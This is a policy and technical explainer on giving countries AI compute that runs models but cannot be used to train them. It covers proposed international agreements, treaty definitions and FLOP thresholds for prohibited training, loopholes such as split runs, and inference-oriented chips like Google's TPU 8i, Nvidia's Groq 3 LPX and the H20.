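# Providing AI compute for inference while preventing its use for training

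## What inference-only sharing is meant to achieve, and how the two workloads differ

Inference-only compute is computing capacity that one party supplies to another, or lets it keep, on condition that it is used to run AI models and not to train them. Training produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that make up a trained model. Inference uses a trained model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. ChatGPT, for example, performs inference when it answers a question. Its training happened earlier and took weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI computation.

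Inference-only sharing comes up mainly in plans for international agreements on advanced AI. A country that accepts it can use AI in its hospitals and offices but gives up training frontier models, the most capable of their day. Both sides then want proof that the country isn't training such models, because the same accelerators can handle both training and inference, and switching between them takes only a change of software.

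Much of the vocabulary for that proof comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a design for monitoring large training runs. The prover runs the hardware and wants to show that it is keeping the rules, and the verifier checks whether it is. Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier may be a government overseeing its own companies or a foreign state overseeing another. Shavit argues that a usable system has to be cheap, keep the prover's weights and training data secret, and withstand government hacking teams.

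### The proposals

Shavit compares the task with controlling uranium. The same centrifuges can make reactor-grade uranium for power stations or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check which kind a country is making. Shavit credits this arrangement with helping to limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, while 33 countries have nuclear power.

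Shavit wanted to distinguish safe training from dangerous training, which need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The comparison with reactor fuel and bomb material might suggest a distinction between inference and training, but he left inference out of his scheme because anyone can copy finished weights without trace and run them on consumer graphics cards, and he thought that policing people's own computers would be unacceptable.

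A nuclear parallel that does fit appears in the online notes to *Article VII* of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A country without nuclear weapons may hold nuclear materials as long as the IAEA can inspect them. Likewise, a country that signs the treaty may keep using its AI chips as long as supervisors can see that it is doing nothing dangerous with them. The notes present this as an incentive to join.

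In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a separate agreement in full. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, each with a veto. Within 120 days, every country would move chip clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia accelerators that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The agreement would ban both training above a fixed number of operations and research into better training algorithms. Existing models would stay in use, so inspectors would first have to establish whether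 a chip is running an existing model or training a new one.

Scher and colleagues would keep the chips running to preserve the uses of existing AI, relying on monitoring backed by a will to enforce. They concede the risk that a country could leave the agreement and turn its inference machines back to training. If the coalition instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

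The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). The scenario sets out, year by year, what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes the plan for chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones (the project expects to find 98.5% of them) and move nearly all chips into data centres that each side can audit.

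Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that those data centres come in two kinds. Inference centres serve customers and stay as private as they are today. Training centres do all research and all training of new models, and they publish their activity for anyone to read. He thinks limits on the bandwidth between chips would make an inference centre extremely inefficient for training.

The split between inference and training serves a different purpose in each plan. For Scher and colleagues, it is the first step in separating what a country may do from what it mostly may not. In Plan A, many companies continue training, up to a ceiling that the governments raise together, and the split separates private work from public work. A secret training run in an inference centre would be serious under Plan A because everyone else relies on openness about research to check that the remaining rules are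 being followed.

Under Plan A, if a country walks out and the deal collapses, the parties also destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that a renewed race would not start with ten or a hundred times the compute. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report his estimate that verification would cost single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. They also report that the team behind the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort and, in one scheme, purpose-built verification hardware.

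All these plans assume that running existing models is tolerable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that once a model could do catastrophic harm through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. According to notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site from August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assessment is now dated, since a year later Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI systems wrote huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they had not fully automated the research.

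### Sharing compute and converting it

"Sharing" covers two different situations. In the first, a provider offers a country compute in return for joining the agreement. This could be chips, a data centre, or time on someone else's data centre. In the second, a country keeps the large data centres it already owns but agrees with a rival to convert them to inference, because the rival worries about what the country might train on them.

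Most of the technical work addresses conversion. Marsh makes the political case for it in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. He argues that if the only way to be sure a data centre trains nothing is to unplug it, a great deal of value will be lost, and AI companies will lobby hard against losing their main source of revenue. He proposes that the US government pay for a retrofitting package that lets a data centre run models from an approved list and do nothing else. Trials would begin on small American sites. New data centres would then have to be ready for quick conversion, and an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors would stand by in case of a deal. Engineers working on verification have a similar setting in mind. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists "inference vs. training" first among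 the things its proposed system could check.

Few proposals for sharing the benefits of AI specify which workloads the recipient may run, and none of those described here sets out inference-only chips or credits as the reward for joining. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use" among the benefits that might persuade reluctant countries to join, but do not elaborate. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, other countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems generate. This compute is not limited to inference. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that anyone with equal compute could train a comparable one, and that middle powers would receive a share of compute as a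 condition of joining. Restricting that share to inference would defeat the purpose, because recipients could not use it to train their own models. The project forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

A provider that builds a data centre for someone else can choose the chips and cabling before handing it over. Conversion starts from hardware that the owner chose for training, knows well and uses to store trade secrets and customers' data. In a deal between the United States and China, each country would also be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Methods good enough for conversion should mostly work for gifts too. Methods designed for gifts probably would not work for conversion, because they could require replacing every chip in a rival's fleet, which would be slow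 and very expensive.

### What the chips compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, and the last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

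Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and have to fetch weights from memory again for each token. Memory speed therefore usually limits how fast they can decode, so operators decode for many users together so that each fetch serves all of them. The chips also store some intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the text so far in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

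Training begins with the same forward pass, on text whose next token is already known. The software compares the model's scores with the actual next token and computes the error. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. These values make up the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the error. Many of the forward pass's intermediate results have to stay in memory until the backward pass has used them.

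Another program, the optimizer, turns the gradient into an update to the weights. Adam, the best-known optimizer, bases each update on two running averages that it keeps for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state.

Training a single copy of a large model on trillions of tokens would take too long, so developers train several copies in parallel. Each copy computes a gradient from its own slice of the data. The copies then average their gradients over the interconnect, the network that carries data between accelerators, and all make the same update, so they begin the next step identical. Copies that only do inference have no gradients to average, so one can serve users in Ohio and another users in Osaka with no traffic between them. Anthropic accordingly expects frontier training to need 5-gigawatt data centres in 2028, and inference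 to need a broad network of data centres across the United States.

### The arithmetic for one model

The compute for each workload can be roughly estimated from N, the number of active parameters, which are the weights used to process a given token. Inference takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, because each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token. The forward pass accounts for 2N and the backward pass for 4N, because at each layer the backward pass calculates both how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to continue the calculation in the layer before. Both estimates exclude the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

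Memory depends on the number formats that the developer chooses. A common recipe for training with Adam mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

| Held for each parameter | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient, 16-bit | none | 2 bytes |
| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | none | 4 bytes |
| Optimizer state, two 32-bit averages | none | 8 bytes |
| Total | 2 bytes | 16 bytes |

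Operators often compress the weights for inference to one byte or half a byte each. Inference also needs memory for the KV cache, while training needs additional memory for stored intermediate results.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a Chinese model with published weights. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Inference therefore takes 2 × 37 billion, or 74 billion, FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 74 trillion. Training took 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, FLOP per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for the model.

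For memory all 671 billion parameters count, active or not. At one byte each, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, which nine H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece can hold. At 16 bytes each, the training recipe in the table needs 10.7 terabytes, or about 135 H100s, before any room for intermediate results. (DeepSeek used shorter formats for some of this, so its real figure was lower.)

### Operations, memory and traffic

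Inference and training differ physically in the operations that chips perform, the memory they use and the data they exchange, and controls on compute can use these differences.

Training includes backward passes and weight updates, which never occur in inference, so a verifier who could see each operation could easily tell the two apart. The total number of operations is much less useful for this. Serving 44 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes as many operations as training it did, and a large service can reach that volume. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, as the forward pass does. In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs and then learns from them, so much of the training run is inference.

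According to the table, training needs eight times as much memory as inference, and the gap widens if the operator compresses the weights for inference. But full memory is weak evidence of training, because KV caches fill whatever room is available during inference. DeepSeek-V3's cache needs about 70 kilobytes per token, so a thousand conversations of 10,000 tokens each take up about 700 gigabytes, more than the compressed weights. The contents of memory are better evidence, because inference needs no gradients or optimizer state. Its weights also stay the same from day to day, so an inspector can in principle compare them with an approved copy.

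Training and inference differ most in how much data they exchange. A full gradient for DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit numbers is 1.3 terabytes, and two copies training together by the standard method have to combine gradients of that size after every step. By DeepSeek's account of the run, a step took roughly twenty seconds. In that time, a copy serving 20,000 tokens a second would send out less than two megabytes of text, about 800,000 times less. Inference does move a lot of data inside the group of chips that holds one copy, and also when an operator does prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. The contrast therefore appears at the boundary of a group, not on every cable. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirm that bandwidth limits affect the two workloads differently. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site use the same gap to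 argue for low-bandwidth cables, but specify that it holds for the algorithms of 2025. A developer who found a way to train with less frequent or smaller exchanges would narrow the gap.

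## What counts as prohibited training

An agreement on inference-only compute has to define training before anyone can check for it. Training is hard to define because developers do many things with a finished model that are neither ordinary use nor training a new one. They fine-tune it for a particular hospital or language, attach small trained components to it, and use it to generate training data for other models.

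Drafters could define prohibited training in three ways. An operation ban forbids any change to weights. A FLOP threshold allows training runs up to some number of operations and forbids larger ones. A permitted list names the weights and code that may run and forbids everything else.

Actual plans mix these approaches. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that limit a training run's FLOP, require a licence for it, or restrict its data and algorithms. Marsh's retrofitting package is a permitted list, since it would let a data centre run only approved models. Plan A starts with something close to an operation ban. The two governments halt all new training runs and refit existing data centres for inference while they build new ones for research. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change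 the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme could do this in six months to a year. But he also describes the refitted centres as unable to do "big training runs", which sounds more like a threshold.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by another search or learning method. Parameters include the weights. The definition names pre-training (the first, long run on large datasets), fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material) and reinforcement learning. It has no minimum size, so it would serve for an operation ban. Scher and colleagues attach thresholds to it instead:

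| Size of one run | New model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

To get approval for a training run, a developer gives the coalition's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then agree in writing. The run may use only techniques on a whitelist, which covers training methods rather than models. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

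Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 takes 222 billion FLOP per token, so 10²² FLOP is enough for 45 billion tokens and 10²³ for 450 billion. Its original training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would be illegal. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. This is part of their reason for leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A developer can't lower the count by using shorter number formats, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

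The lower limit for finished models deals with weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. They consider it infeasible to stop people from running these models but feasible to stop large modifications. They write in their notes that the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but their definition covers any run that follows pre-training, so it would apply to new models too.

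A fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The agreement's research ban is meant to prevent these efficiency gains. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also make an immediate change to the thresholds, lasting thirty days.

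### How existing rules count later changes

Existing laws that refer to training compute use it to determine which developers have duties to regulators, not to ban training runs. These laws have therefore needed rules for cases where someone later modifies a model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under its recitals, this total includes compute for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them start in August 2026.

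A limit of one third of a model's original training compute would be far too high for a treaty meant to stop training. For DeepSeek-V3, it would allow a modification of up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would allow a modification using ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's entire training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so dividing the work into stages doesn't help a developer stay below the threshold. More models will exceed it as compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above it by 2026 and more than 200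 by 2030.

American export guidance from May 2025 warns companies that they may need a licence to supply advanced chips, or access to them, if they know that the chips will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in certain countries, including China. The guidance interprets licensing rules that were already in force and sets no FLOP threshold. On the day it appeared, the Commerce Department also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A test of the customer's purpose is of little use for inference-only compute, because the verifier wants to rule out all training.

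### Seven cases

Full fine-tuning, which may change every weight in a model, is easy to classify. An operation ban forbids it, a threshold allows a limited amount, and a permitted list excludes both the training program and the new weights.

A ban on changing "the model's weights" arguably doesn't cover LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a layer whose weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, or 16.8 million weights, LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A and B together hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. The definition in the draft agreement covers LoRA because A and B are parameters too.

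LoRA uses much less memory than full fine-tuning, since only the small matrices need gradients and optimizer state, but it reduces arithmetic far less. The backward pass still runs through the frozen layers and skips only their weight gradients, so training takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N. A FLOP threshold therefore applies to LoRA much as it does to full fine-tuning, but a verifier looking for optimizer state in memory would find far less of it.

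In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs, called rollouts. An operation ban forbids the weight updates, but a country could still generate rollouts on its inference chips and send them elsewhere. Under a compute threshold, someone has to decide whether rollouts count, because the phrase "any computational process" could be read as covering rollouts or only the weight updates. The decision matters because rollouts can account for most of the compute.

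A similar gap exists for synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another. Generating it is inference, so every draft allows it. Generating a trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. EU rules would count that compute toward the total for the model trained on those tokens, but Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run leaves it out. A country with inference-only compute could therefore generate most of the data for a training run in another country, or for one after it has left the agreement.

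Learning at test time is the most awkward case for an operation ban. Some systems briefly train on the material in a user's request, answer, and then discard the altered weights. This uses backward passes and changes weights, so the ban forbids it even though no new model is kept. Drafters could exempt temporary changes, but an inspector would then have to establish that the operator deleted them. Some experimental designs are even harder to classify because they include small internal weights that the model updates as it reads each token. Whether those weights count as parameters or working memory is a matter of definition.

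Long-term memory stored as text does not change a model's weights. The system writes notes about its work, and the software puts relevant ones into later prompts. Scher and colleagues exclude "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model" from their list of frontier training methods, and give prompting as an example. An assistant could therefore learn a ministry's procedures over several years without any training in the legal sense. The notes would conflict with a permitted list only if they included programs that the model had written and later ran, because those would be undeclared code.

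The drafts differ most on small research experiments. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the draft agreement's thresholds allow without notice. Such a model is harmless, but researchers use experiments of this size to find the better algorithms that make thresholds obsolete. The separate research ban would forbid the experiment if it aimed to improve general-purpose training but allow it if it aimed to improve, for example, medical diagnosis, so inspectors would need to know what the experimenter was trying to learn.

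| Case | Operation ban | FLOP threshold, as in the draft agreement | Permitted list of weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Forbidden | Permitted up to 10²² FLOP, and up to 10²³ with approval | Forbidden |
| LoRA | Forbidden if the ban covers added weights; otherwise unclear | Permitted up to 10²² FLOP, and up to 10²³ with approval | Training forbidden; running an approved add-on permitted |
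| Reinforcement learning | Updates forbidden, rollouts permitted | Permitted within the limits; unclear whether rollouts count | Updates forbidden, rollouts from a listed model permitted |
| Synthetic data generation | Permitted | Permitted and not counted | Permitted |
| Learning at test time | Forbidden unless the ban exempts temporary changes | Permitted; unclear whether many requests add up | Forbidden unless the listed code includes it |
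| Long-term memory as text | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted; unclear if the memory contains programs |
| Small research experiments | Forbidden | Permitted up to 10²² FLOP, unless the research ban applies | Forbidden |

### Many small runs

Suppose a developer wants to train DeepSeek-V3 on another 486 billion tokens. A single run would take 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft agreement prohibits. The developer instead does twelve runs of 40.5 billion tokens, each starting from the weights and optimizer state that the previous run saved. Each run takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the developer doesn't have to report any of them. Training software routinely saves and reloads its state this way to recover from crashes, and the final model is in effect the one the single run would have produced. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could finish all twelve runs in about 30 hours.

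The draft's definitions and its article on training give no rule for adding such runs together. Inspectors could argue that the twelve runs are one "computational process", and another article restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. A government caught doing this would argue that the runs are separate. The treaty would be better if it adopted SB 53's approach and kept a running total of the compute used to train each set of weights.

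To keep that total, inspectors would need to know where each model came from. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that two files are identical, but changing one weight changes the whole fingerprint, so inspectors would also need training records that link each model to its predecessor. Models from before the agreement need a starting total. Scher and colleagues in effect set it at zero, since they treat any new training of an old model as post-training with its own limit.

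Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which makes training compute harder to count. Suppose a model has already had 5 × 10²² FLOP of further training. A developer makes two copies, trains each for another 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on different data, and averages the results. The merged model's total should be 6.8 × 10²² FLOP. Adding the totals of the two copies would count their shared training twice and give 1.18 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit. Counting only one copy's total would leave out half of the new training, and a developer could exploit that by training many copies in parallel.

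Counting training compute along each line of descent also works for learning at test time. If DeepSeek-V3 trained on 10,000 tokens for each request, 4.5 million requests would use 10²² FLOP in total. Counting that total for the whole data centre would flag the service as a training run. But each request starts from the original weights and discards its changes afterwards, so no model accumulates more than the training from one request.

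Cumulative counting gives too low a total if the developer leaves a run out of the model's family tree. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that the compute in all declared workloads adds up to what the data centre actually used, as estimated from sensors such as power meters. The proposed methods are for activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. The example above takes little more than a day on 1,000 chips, so the check would reveal it only if the margin of error were small. Cumulative counting therefore requires developers to account for small runs, even when the rule is aimed at large ones.

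### Capping the share spent on research

Kokotajlo has suggested limiting the share of compute that AI companies use for research and training, which would need none of this bookkeeping. He told 80,000 Hours that leading companies use perhaps half their compute this way, and that it would be better if they used 20%, with the other 80% serving customers. He presented this as a tentative idea that the United States could adopt alone, before any deal with China. He guessed that progress would slow by 25 or 50%, while AI services would get slightly cheaper because more chips would be free to provide them. He thinks China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. He also thinks enforcement would be relatively easy, since a government would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing.

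The cap distinguishes customer use from research rather than inference from training. Synthetic data, rollouts and AI agents that write research code would presumably all count towards the 20%, even though they are inference and every ban described above allows them. But the government has to judge who counts as a customer, and a company could try to get around the cap by setting up a research subsidiary and selling it tokens.

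A cap set as a share of a company's chips also allows more research compute as the company adds chips. If a company that used half its chips for research is limited to 20%, it returns to its earlier amount of research compute once its stock is two and a half times as large. A company with a million H100s could keep 200,000 for research, enough to reach the draft agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half. Such a cap may be acceptable for slowing a race between companies that train anyway, but it can't replace a ban meant to keep a recipient from training frontier models at all.

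IFP, an American think tank, proposed a conditional version in 2026. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would move its compute and staff towards inference, new applications or safety research. Unlike Kokotajlo's cap, which would apply from the start, IFP's version would not restrict research until there was evidence of danger. This depends on governments measuring the danger in time, which IFP itself considers policymakers poorly equipped to do.

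### A narrow ban or a broad one

A narrow ban stops only large training runs, and the argument for it is that most training is local and harmless. A country may want a model that handles its language well or follows its clinical guidelines, and it may be unwilling to send patient records abroad for training. The 45 billion tokens that the draft agreement allows for DeepSeek-V3 would cover many such projects. Countries would also find it easier to join an agreement that allowed this kind of training.

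A threshold has two weaknesses, however. First, as Baker and colleagues point out, proving that a run stayed below a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold is low enough to be safe. Small amounts of further training can matter a lot. DeepSeek reports that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about a twentieth of the chip time used to train V3. The same fraction of V3's operations would be about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly above the draft's limit for finished models, and better methods could soon bring it below that limit. Second, a verifier who finds a backward pass learns very little, because it could belong to a permitted run. The verifier has to measure the run and add it to the others.

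Under a broad ban, a single backward pass or a single changed weight is a violation. A list of permitted workloads is stricter still, and inspectors can check compliance by comparing what runs with what the operator declared. That simplicity matters a lot when the party proving compliance is a rival state.

A broad ban would still leave room for local adaptation, because it need not cover every chip in the country. A hospital could use an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s to fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens in about a week. At 16 bytes per parameter, this would take 480 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory. For larger models, the country could do the training in a monitored training centre, or ask the provider to do it, and then have the new weights added to the permitted list. The provider could delay or refuse, so the country would need some right of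 appeal. Still, the best arrangement for inference-only compute is probably a broad ban inside the large inference data centres and a threshold with cumulative counting elsewhere.

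## Programmable chips designed for inference

A provider of compute for inference can try to choose chips that are bad at training. Chipmakers already sell accelerators built for inference, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists inference-only chips among the possible building blocks of a verification system. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. But nearly all inference chips are programmable, so they can load any model and run any sequence of operations the operator's software gives them. Such a chip may train slowly, but a recipient can make up for that with more chips or more time.

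### Why decode needs memory and training needs arithmetic

The roofline model, a standard way to estimate how fast a chip can run a task, assumes the chip can do at most P operations per second and move at most B bytes per second between its memory and its arithmetic units. A task with F operations and M bytes of traffic therefore takes at least F/P seconds or M/B seconds, whichever is longer. Memory bandwidth is the bottleneck when the task's operations per byte, F/M, are below P/B. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move up to 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its P/B is about 295 operations per byte.

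A typical weight matrix in a model with 70 billion parameters is 8,192 × 8,192. Applying it to T tokens takes 2 × 8,192² × T operations. The chip also has to read the weights and inputs and write the outputs, a total of 2 × (8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × T) bytes with 16-bit numbers.

| Work | Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Most of the H100's arithmetic it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode for one user | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
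| Decode for 64 users | 64 | 63 | 21% |
| Prefill or training | 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |

The backward pass multiplies matrices of the same sizes, so it keeps the arithmetic units busy too.

Serving more users at once moves decode towards the arithmetic limit, but decode may never reach it, because each conversation has its own KV cache. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache of a 4,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes. To produce the next token, the chip reads the whole cache and does about 140 billion operations. That is 107 operations per byte, not counting reads of the weights. An H100 decoding such conversations can therefore use little more than a third of its arithmetic capacity, however many users it serves.

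A designer can make decode cheaper by leaving out some arithmetic units and spending the money on faster memory. The designer can also add SRAM, which is very fast memory on the processor itself but takes up a lot of chip area. Shorter number formats reduce memory traffic, to a quarter when weights use 4 bits instead of 16. The scale-up network, the fast links that let a group of chips work as one, can be smaller because an inference group only has to hold one copy of the model. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), the major chipmakers instead shipped one design for both prefill and decode for a long time, and its bandwidth per operation kept falling.

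These changes make a chip less suitable for training, but they don't remove anything that training needs. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit numbers, and in 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format.

### Google's and Nvidia's inference chips

In 2026 Google split its accelerator, the TPU, into a training chip called TPU 8t and an inference chip called TPU 8i. The chips differ only modestly, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The 8i has a third more memory and a third more memory bandwidth than the 8t. It also has three times as much SRAM, which Google sized for the KV caches of reasoning models, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Its peak 4-bit arithmetic is 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, against 12.6 × 10¹⁵ for the 8t. P/B, the ratio of peak arithmetic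 to memory bandwidth, is therefore about 1,170 operations per byte for the 8i and 1,930 for the 8t. The networks differ more, with scale-up groups of 1,152 chips for the 8i and 9,600 for the 8t, according to StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

The TPU 8i can train models. It has 80% of the training chip's peak arithmetic throughput, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as "optimized for post-training and inference", where post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Google has since added two related chips. The TPU 8tx is meant for confidential inference, but Google also recommends it for small-scale training. The TPU 8i Max has double the 8i's compute, which would put it well above the training chip.

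Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a much more specialised design. Nvidia licensed the technology from the chip startup Groq in December 2025 and announced full production in August 2026. Most accelerators keep a model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor, but Groq's chips, called LPUs, rely on SRAM. Nvidia lists only 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, but the chip can read it at 150 terabytes per second, 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth. A rack of 256 LPUs reads 40,000 terabytes per second and, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, performs 315 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so P/B is about 8. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports a benchmark in which the system produced 3,400 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model with a context of 100,000 tokens.

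An LPX rack would be a very poor machine for training large models. Its 128 gigabytes of SRAM could hold the training state of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter, with no room for intermediate results. The rack's 12 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold the state of a model almost a hundred times larger, but that memory is far slower. LPUs also follow a schedule that software fixes in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inflexible ordering might make some inference chips useless for training, but it expects determined users to work hard to get around this. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, so the schedule alone is unlikely to prevent training. The same work cites a 2023 blog post about training on Inferentia, a chip that Amazon designed for inference.

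Nvidia sells LPX racks as part of a system that includes Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt, and during decode the GPUs and LPUs share the work on every layer. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains that the LPUs act as an add-on within the GPUs' normal software. A recipient of this system therefore also gets the Rubin GPUs, which Nvidia calls flexible and general-purpose, and which are among the best training chips available. To supply only the LPUs, a provider would need a version that works without the GPUs.

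### The H20

The United States has already tried letting a rival buy chips that decode well and train badly, though this was largely a side effect. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe its export controls as meant to constrain the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. The rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its peak trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a chip of its size. The rules set no limit on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100. (Its predecessor, the H800, kept the H100's arithmetic but had slower links.)

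| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.2 |
| Links to nearby chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1 |
| P/B, operations per byte | 295 | 37 | 0.13 |

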